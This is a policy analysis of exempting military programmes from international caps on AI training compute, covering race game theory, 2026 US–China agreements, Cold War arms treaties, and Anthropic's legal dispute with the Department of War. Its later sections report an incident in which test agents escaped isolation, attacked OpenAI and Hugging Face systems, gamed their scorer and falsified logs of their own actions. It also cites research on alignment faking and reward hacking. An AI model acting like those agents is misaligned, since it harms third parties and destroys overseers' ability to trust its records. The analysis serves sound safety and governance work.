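Katzke and Futerman reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of a race to superintelligence. They think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and races only if it expects its rival to race. In their example, two states that hold back get 10 each and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits this account only if the second player's number comes first.) A state that expects its rival to hold back therefore has no reason to cheat.

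They reach this result by arguing that even the winner of a race would be in great danger. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, rivals would see a project to build it as a threat to their existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The winner might also lose control of the system. Even if the winner kept control, the few officials or executives in charge would gain so much power at home that democracy might not survive. An exemption for secret military programmes could make this last problem worse, since it would reserve the most powerful models for the people who already command the army.

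In the previous game, the sole exempt state gains exactly as much as its rival loses. Katzke and Futerman instead assume that states care mainly about survival, so a lead is worth little to a state but a rival's lead could be a disaster. Suppose being the only exempt state is worth 1, being the only capped state is worth −10, and pC is 2. If its rival accepts the cap, a state gets 0 under the cap and 1 − 2 = −1 with an exemption, so it prefers the cap. If its rival is exempt, it gets −10 − 2 = −12 under the cap and −2 − 2 = −4 with its own exemption, so it prefers the exemption. In general, there is a trust dilemma when pC is greater than the gain from leading but less than the loss from falling behind.

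Some US policymakers seem to want the lead for its own sake. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman noted at the time that this idea had not yet greatly influenced US military or industrial policy. They also quote the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, on using AI for "robust military superiority", which sounds like a wish to win rather than just to avoid losing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful and argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

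Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. This holds with their numbers, since a state should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. But the result depends heavily on how bad it is to hold back alone. In their example, a state that does so gets 0, only slightly worse than the 1 it would get in a race. If it got −50 because its survival was at stake, it would need to be about 86% sure that its rival would cooperate. Their whole argument assumes that survival is at stake, so 86% seems closer to the situation they describe.

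Their argument also applies best to models much more powerful than many draft caps would forbid. Nobody expects models just above a cap of, say, 10^24 FLOP to defeat a nuclear power. A defence ministry would want them for ordinary work such as sorting satellite images or finding flaws in software. Such a model would give a state a modest advantage over its rivals and seems to pose little risk to the state that trains it, so the prisoner's dilemma probably describes the situation better. States have the most reason to accept a cap on their own programmes if they think the models it forbids could destroy them.

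### What governments agreed to in 2026

In February 2026, 85 states attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, and 35 of them signed its declaration of principles. The United States and China did not sign. The declaration is not binding. It covers how armed forces use AI, such as keeping people responsible for what weapons do, and does not limit how they train models. Since the two governments would not sign these principles, they seem unlikely to sign a binding cap on training soon, although their reasons for refusing may have had little to do with the principles.

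The White House accord of September 2026 covers training, but only by companies. Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" and to have outside auditors check the controls. The accord is voluntary and not a new law, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It sets no limit on training compute.

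The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord's text. The accord assigns responsibility to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" and suggests that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. If Congress copied that wording, the law would not cover a defence department that trained its own model.

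Trump and Xi also agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Bessent described the plans for a wider dialogue on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries would warn each other directly about serious incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. Neither measure limits training, and a rule about testing before release would miss most military models, which are never released. The incident channel could be more useful if governments used it to report accidents in their own secret programmes, but nothing published about it shows that they would have to.

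Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The agreement concerns only the use of AI, and Bessent added that it would not affect the competition between the two countries. VOA reports that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

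The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Unlike the American account, it does not mention military decisions. Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no further details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

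The Shenzhen agreement to keep a person involved in major military operations is weak evidence that either country would accept a training cap. That promise is easy to make because generals want to make those decisions anyway, and no rival could easily check whether they do. A training cap would deny an army something it wants, and other states would ask for proof of compliance. The leaders' remarks about control may matter more. In the two-state game, a government gives up its exemption when it believes that its own programme is dangerous enough. Both presidents have now said publicly that people might lose control of AI or that it might become too powerful, though neither has said this about his own country's military programmes.

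### Limits that the superpowers accepted on their own weapons

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager find no clear historical case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology without having a ready substitute for it. This fits the argument of the paper on civilian AI, which Trager also led, because it makes sense to start with companies if armed forces never give up a weapon they cannot replace.

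The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a good test because both countries agreed to limit their own armed forces. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements on long-range weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of shorter-range missiles.

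| Treaty | What it limited | What the parties could still use | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and submarines | Bombers, and more warheads on each missile | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences, to two sites in each country and later one | The threat of nuclear retaliation | The US withdrew in 2002 |
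| SALT II, 1979 | Total missile launchers and heavy bombers | Medium-range missiles | Never entered into force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Similar missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft | The US withdrew in 2019 |

Both SALT agreements support the claim. They limited the number of launchers, and the two countries responded to the first agreement by putting more warheads on each missile. The INF Treaty went further and eliminated almost 2,700 missiles, but each side could still hit the same targets from the sea or the air. The treaty also shows that the superpowers could set aside their secrecy when they wanted an agreement enough, since each let the other's inspectors keep watch outside one of its missile factories for 13 years.

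The ABM Treaty is the best candidate for a counterexample. Only missile defence could shoot down a long-range missile, so in that sense the two countries gave up a technology that had no substitute. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager could answer that missile defence is meant to prevent a nuclear attack, and that the threat of retaliation already did this. They could also say that missile defence was not a powerful technology in 1972, because it worked badly and an attacker could overwhelm it cheaply. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the claim hard to disprove. Almost any weapon has a substitute if the substitute only needs to serve the same broad purpose, and one can always say that a state thought little of a weapon it gave up. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons raise the same difficulty, because the largest powers that signed them also had nuclear weapons.

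The most useful part of the ABM Treaty for a training cap is its limit on development and testing. It forbade both countries to develop, test or deploy missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. US negotiators told the Senate that the ban on development applied from field testing onwards and left laboratory research free, because satellites could not observe work inside a laboratory. The superpowers therefore accepted limits on developing their own military technology, but only where each could monitor the other. Training a model is closer to laboratory work than to a missile test, but the largest training runs need data centres that are much easier to find than a laboratory.

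The treaties also depended on rough equality and on having only two parties that mattered. The United States agreed to SALT once the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles. When the United States left the INF Treaty, it accused Russia of cheating, but it also complained that China, which had never joined, was building missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having. A cap on military AI would have the same problem if a third country could afford to train above it.

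Under a training cap, armed forces could still use models just below the limit, give those models more computing power when they run, and build specialised systems for particular tasks. Katzke and Futerman would leave military drones and automated cyberwarfare to separate agreements, so an army could keep the AI in its weapons even if it lost its largest general-purpose models. These substitutes would make a cap less protective but easier for a defence ministry to accept. If Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager are right, governments will be most willing to include their own programmes while they still believe smaller models are nearly as useful to them. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defence when it barely worked, and the United States left the treaty once it had decided to build a national system.

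## Who would train models under an exemption, and could civilian developers move into it?

Private companies would probably do much of the training under a defence exemption, because they already train the largest models and employ most of the people who know how to do it. There is no public evidence that any defence ministry or intelligence agency has trained a general-purpose model as large as the companies' biggest. An exemption for armed forces could therefore cover the same companies that the cap was meant to restrict.

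### Who trains the largest models now

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a general-purpose model made by Anthropic, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, began using Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security work. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Once Anthropic has supplied a trained model, it cannot see the department's prompts or alter the model. Unlike ordinary software, Claude can be improved only by training a new model, so the department depends on Anthropic for each new generation.

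The department's recent plans also rely on commercial models. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes GenAI.mil, a platform launched in December 2025 to bring leading models to the department's 3 million personnel. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo with an "AI Model Parity" requirement, which Courtney explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. It aims to give the department the newest models within 30 days of their public release. The memo's title, "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026), does not suggest that the department would accept smaller models.

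The most prominent public programme of state-run training in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It directs the Department of Energy to train models on supercomputers at its national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. A month earlier, the department had announced plans for a machine at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which would be enough to train a model near the highest proposed caps. But the mission's stated aims are mainly scientific, and even this programme relies partly on private AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, which the department has recruited to help.

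In China, too, companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba train the best-known models. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the state encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, staff and facilities. The army can use many Chinese models without a contract, because the companies publish them for anyone to download. Its researchers have also used foreign models. In 2024 a group that included people from the army's Academy of Military Science described an intelligence tool built on Llama, a model from the American company Meta.

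Outsiders do not know whether the US National Security Agency (NSA) or China's army trains large models of its own, or how many chips either one has, because any such programme would be secret. The public evidence shows only that both countries' armed forces use models trained by companies, and that evidence is much stronger for the United States than for China.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

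Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic it must accept "all lawful uses" before Claude could go on GenAI.mil. Hegseth's memo then required similar wording in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions, partly because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for such work.

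On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court pointed out that these threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

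| Law | Who can be a supply chain risk | Ruling | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252, a 2010 law on defence purchasing | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | A California district court struck down the designation on 27 August | A permanent injunction blocks it |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product | A Washington appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, by 2 votes to 1 | The department can still exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

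The difference in wording partly explains the two results. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the appeals court counted using training to build restrictions into a model as a way to "manipulate" it, whatever the supplier's motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the appeals court distinguished the California ruling instead of rejecting its reasoning.

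The judges also disagreed about why the government had excluded Anthropic. The California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. It noted that the restrictions on military use were purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the appeals court's majority concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The majority said that restrictions in Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company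 that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant a rehearing. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

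The dispute shows how much the government wants the best models. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Anthropic about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here". The California court also cited news reports that in April the NSA had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws. On 20 November Michael was still complaining that Anthropic would not let the department use its models for weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a blog's repost of press coverage. That complaint is broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

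The dispute is weaker evidence that the department would reject a training cap, because it concerned a supplier's own limits on how the military uses a model. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". A cap in a treaty or statute would be law, and the department did not claim to be above the law. Still, the government would have to agree to that law first. The department fought hard over two restrictions on use, and it would probably fight harder against a rule that denied it the model altogether.

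Hegseth's strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media. The board could presumably waive a cap that existed only as department policy, but not one that Congress had enacted.

### Early access to companies' models

Under a US executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can volunteer to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The NSA runs classified tests under the order (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The order states that it creates no licence requirement (article on Mondaq, 2026).

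Events later that month made the scheme look less voluntary. Anthropic had given the government a preview of its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and had worked with it to reduce the risks. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals, so it switched the models off worldwide. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June. The Mondaq article describes a policy of "unfettered access" for the government and restricted access for people abroad. This may make the policy sound more deliberate than it was, because the controls were brief and the government had a separate reason for them, reports that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards.

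Outsiders cannot easily judge the scheme. The White House finalised its rules in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the rules covered.

Early access is useful to the government only while companies keep training better models. If a cap stopped that training, agencies would soon have little new to test or buy. They would have a strong reason to want the training to continue under a defence exemption, with the companies' engineers doing the work.

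The oversight that companies have accepted might not apply to work they do under an exemption. On 3 December the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but none of the milestones in that report concerns classified projects.

### How a commercial model could become a defence project

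Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^25 FLOP but exempts models intended for military use. A laboratory that had been planning a commercial model needing 5 × 10^25 FLOP could still go ahead with it in five steps.

1. The laboratory offers the planned model to a defence ministry, which really does want one for analysing intelligence.
2. They sign a contract. It can be worth much less than the training costs, because the exemption depends on what the model is for and not on who pays.
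3. The laboratory adds some military data and trains the model it had already designed, with the same staff and in the same data centre.
4. The ministry receives a copy and the laboratory keeps one. US defence contractors usually keep ownership of software that they develop at their own expense, and license it to the government.
5. A year later the laboratory asks to sell the model to civilians, arguing that the computing is already spent and that hospitals and schools might as well benefit.

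None of these steps requires anyone to lie. The cap delays the commercial release by a year but does not reduce the size of the training run. The last step would put a regulator in a difficult position, because refusing the request would not undo the training, and granting it would encourage other laboratories to do the same.

A laboratory could also profit from the model without releasing it, by using it to write the laboratory's software or to generate training data for a smaller model that stays under the cap. The strict counting rule in *Keep the Future Human* would prevent the laboratory from training the smaller model this way, because the larger model's compute would count toward the smaller one's total. The rule would not prevent the laboratory from using the larger model to write software.

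The government might also start the process. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act concerned a model that already existed, and it is less clear whether the law would let him order a new training run. But a laboratory might agree to one without being ordered to if a cap had ended its main line of work.

The model might also have fewer safeguards than the commercial version would have. Under the appeals court's ruling, an American supplier that trains restrictions into its model risks exclusion from defence work. Henderson warned in her dissent that contractors would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat. An exempt model could therefore be larger than any lawful civilian model and more likely to carry out dangerous requests.

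### Which wordings leave this open

An exemption defined by purpose is the easiest for civilian developers to move into, since a laboratory needs only a willing ministry and a plausible military use. Requiring that the purpose be "exclusively" military, as the EU AI Act does, would affect only civilian sales.

An exemption by owner, covering only state bodies, looks stricter. An AI company could not train an exempt model on its own account and would probably lose the right to sell it. But how strict the exemption is depends largely on what the state must own. The US government owns its three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, but contractors run them and employ most of the staff. An AI company could run a government computing site in the same way. If the treaty required the state to own only the building and the chips, the company could keep the finished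 model. If the state also had to own the model, the company would gain much less, although its engineers would still bring what they learned back to their civilian work. In China an exemption by owner could be especially loose, because the state owns many large companies and could place a civilian project inside one.

Listing exempt facilities would leave civilian developers the least room to use the exemption, provided that the treaty also limited the number of chips at each site and kept the models there. Without a chip limit, a government could expand a listed base until it could host every laboratory's largest training run. If models could leave the base, a company could train one there and take a copy home. Even with both conditions, the training that the cap was meant to prevent could still happen on the base. The conditions would mainly remove the commercial reason for moving it there.

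### How large an exempt site would have to be

The size of an exempt site depends on the cap it has to exceed. Suppose each Nvidia H100, a common AI chip since 2023, performs 10^15 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Together, 1,000 chips would perform 10^18 FLOP per second, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 chips, which would perform 10^20 FLOP per second, would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

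The table also assumes that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, and rents for $2 an hour. Both are rough figures.

| Training run (FLOP) | H100 chips | Time | Electricity | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 12 days | 1.4 megawatts | $0.6 million |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 12 days | 14 megawatts | $5.6 million |
| 10^27 | 100,000 | 116 days | 140 megawatts | $560 million |

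These times are optimistic because they assume 10^15 operations per second, which is close to the H100's rated maximum. Developers commonly achieve less than half of that, so real runs could easily take two or three times as long, or cost two or three times as much.

A small exempt site could therefore far exceed a low cap. The 1,000 chips in the first row would fit in one building on a military base. Over a year they could train a model with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 30 times a cap of 10^24. An exemption would most weaken the proposals with a cap that low, by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues. Other states would have little chance of noticing how far the site had exceeded the cap.

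Exceeding a cap of 10^27 operations would take a site that uses as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, which would be hard to hide. A government with an exemption would not need to hide it, but its rivals could estimate the programme's size even if inspectors never went inside.

### What might keep exempt programmes small

Civilian laboratories might not want to move into the exemption, because most of their money comes from civilians. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the maximum value of its defence agreement. With so much civilian money available, Anthropic could afford to refuse the department's terms, although it claims that its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

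A cap would weaken this argument. Today a laboratory that trained its best model only for the army would give up civilian sales. Under a cap it could not lawfully sell such a model to civilians anyway, so a defence contract would cost it no revenue. But the training would be hard to fund, because laboratories now raise money from investors who expect huge civilian sales. A ministry would have to replace most of that money unless investors believed the laboratory would later get permission to sell.

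Some staff would refuse to take part. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew it. But this opposition has not kept the leading laboratories out of defence work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A cap might change some researchers' minds, because an exempt programme would be the only place they could still work on the largest models.

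Security clearances could slow a programme more than protests would. The government took 18 months to vet Anthropic before allowing it to support top-secret projects. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get a clearance. A laboratory that moved into classified work would have to exclude them from that work or wait for the rules to change.

Cost would keep most countries from training models under an exemption only if the cap were high. The computing for a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost at least half a billion dollars, and a working programme would also need experiments, failed attempts and highly paid engineers. The United States, which spends close to a trillion dollars a year on defence, could afford this, and China probably could too.

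## What would an exemption do to a limit meant to prevent loss of control?

If the cap were high, a defence exemption would probably leave only a few programmes training above it, while the treaty stopped everyone else. But a single run could be enough to cause a loss of control, so the cap's remaining value would depend on how much having two dangerous runs instead of a dozen reduces the risk.

### Does it matter who trains the model?

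A government can reduce the risk of misuse by choosing carefully who may use a model, but this helps much less if the model itself pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a training run is too dangerous for a company because nobody can reliably control the result, it is also too dangerous for a defence ministry using the same methods.

Scher and colleagues explain why good intentions are not enough to prevent loss of control. An automated process, rather than an engineer, sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can tell from the weights how the model will act in situations unlike its training. Scher and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, meaning how to give it goals that match human values. They say this is true of companies, regulators and international bodies, and nothing suggests that armies know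 more.

A state that risks losing control of AI also takes that risk for everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls this the "unilateralist's curse". If several actors can each do something dangerous and they disagree about how dangerous it is, the least cautious one determines the outcome. An exemption would let some actors decide whether to take the risk, while a full cap would take that decision away from all of them.

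Who trains the model still makes some difference, because the operator decides what tasks to train it on, what it can connect to and who watches it. The size of the run matters too. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, an exempt run of 5 × 10^24 would add little danger, because companies have already trained models of that size. An exempt run a thousand times larger could add much more, and most forms of exemption set no upper limit.

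### Two models of the risk

Suppose that 12 projects would each carry out one dangerous training run without a cap, and that only two would do so under a cap with a defence exemption. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

In the first model, each run has an independent 2% chance of ending in disaster. With n runs, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 21.5% for 12 runs and 4.0% for two. The cap removes more than four fifths of the risk despite the exemption.

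The other model assumes a common-cause failure, in which one flaw makes every project that shares it fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that current alignment methods do not work on models this capable. Each run has a 90% chance of ending in disaster if the methods don't work, and no chance if they do. The chance of at least one disaster in n runs is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.1^n), which is 20.0% for 12 runs and 19.8% for two, so the cap barely reduces the risk.

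| | 12 runs (no cap) | 2 exempt runs | 1 exempt run | No runs (full cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent risks** | 21.5% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| **Common-cause failure** | 20.0% | 19.8% | 18.0% | 0% |

With a common cause, nearly all the danger comes from the first run. An exemption mainly changes who carries out that run.

A shared flaw makes it much less useful to reduce the number of runs without stopping them all, but it does not always make AI more dangerous. The example keeps the total risk about the same in both models, so a single run is nine times as dangerous in the second. If each run had a 2% chance of disaster and they all failed together, the total risk from 12 runs would be 2%, compared with 21.5% if the runs failed independently.

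A shared flaw makes the exemption ruinous only if it also makes disaster likely in each run. The next table shows this. The chance that alignment methods fail stays at 20%, and only how often a run then ends in disaster changes.

| Chance of disaster per run if the methods fail | 12 runs | 2 exempt runs | Share of the risk that the cap removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 74% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 25% |
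| 90% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 1% |

The case against an exemption therefore holds only if projects depend on the same unreliable methods and a failure of those methods usually leads to disaster. Someone who thought the two original models equally likely would put the risk at 20.8% without a cap and 11.9% under a cap with the exemption, so the exemption would leave more than half of the risk in place.

### How much do different projects have in common?

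The best evidence for a common cause is that developers use similar methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines seven alignment techniques and seven conditions under which they might fail. One condition is that a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals, and another is a sudden jump in ability.

Researchers found that three training techniques share almost all their weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three fit easily into the way companies already build models. Most techniques with different weaknesses are expensive or unproven.

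Dung and Mai consider a developer that combines ten safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, concerns safeguards within a single project. It applies even more directly to separate projects that use the same technique, because a flaw in the technique would be present in all of them.

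Studies of ordinary mistakes also suggest that models from different companies are more alike than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some models may have seen answers in training, which would distort the figures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

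This evidence is indirect, because two models that both misjudge an election won't necessarily both resist being switched off. The studies still make it harder to assume that a defence ministry's model would fail independently of everyone else's, especially if the ministry hired a leading AI company to train it. But they give no basis for estimating whether a shared flaw would lead to disaster 10% or 90% of the time.

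### An accident during testing

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows that a model can do harm before anyone releases it. OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with many copies of the models, known as agents, working on separate tasks. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they got around its controls and then broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the harmful activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release.

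Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated independently. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had set up themselves. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for ways to fool the program that scored their tests, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

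OpenAI stopped the agents, so this was not a full loss of control. The company says they obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face and did not affect OpenAI's customers, but it calls the incident a "warning shot". A rule requiring safety tests before release would not have prevented the incident, because it happened during those tests. Military models would go through similar tests.

The causes support both models of risk, and some of them lay in the training. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the research model more likely to cheat in the tests. Developers have known for a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to earn rewards, so other projects probably have the same weakness. A second OpenAI model also took part, but two models from one company are poor evidence about the rest of the industry.

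Other causes were specific to the site. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards from its public products to these tests. When it later repeated the tests, adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the people who handled the July security response did not understand their significance.

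In this case the flaw in training did not make harm inevitable, and better precautions might have prevented it. This favours the lower rows of risk in the second table, at least for current models, but it is less reassuring about more capable ones. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small successful falsifications. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer rather than people, but human monitors rely on the same kind of record.

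### What secrecy would hide

Outsiders learned about the incident fairly quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. It then let the three investigators work at its offices for a total of six days and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but Wijk and colleagues state that the report notes every removal important to their conclusions.

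METR wants future investigators to have much more access. The Decoder reports that they would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A secret military programme would probably not allow this. Its victims might not get an explanation either, and a foreign government that found military AI agents in its networks could easily mistake an accident for a deliberate attack.

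Warnings are most valuable when projects share a flaw. If unreliable alignment methods caused a near miss at a Chinese military laboratory, American developers using the same methods would need to know, though they would learn less from a near miss caused by a careless technician. Secrecy would therefore do the most damage when projects share a flaw, which is also when the exemption would be most dangerous.

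A secret programme could still have independent testers with security clearances, and governments could share a safety warning without revealing the model behind it. Both measures would help, but to share a warning, a ministry would have to admit an embarrassing failure to a rival. Even within OpenAI, an early warning did not reach everyone who needed it.

### How rivals would respond

An exemption could also make each programme take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

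A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If one of n teams reduces its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has increased the risk of disaster without needing to. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ / (en). If μ / (en) is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ / (en).

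In the model, the chance of disaster depends on the number of teams and their enmity only through their product, en. A defence exemption would leave fewer teams but probably more hostile ones, so it could raise or lower the risk. If μ is 1, 12 companies with an enmity of 0.15 have a product of 1.8 and a 44% chance of disaster. Two armed forces with an enmity of 1 have a product of 2 and a 50% chance. If their enmity were 0.5, the chance would be zero. These values are arbitrary, but they show that reducing the number of projects does not guarantee a safer race.

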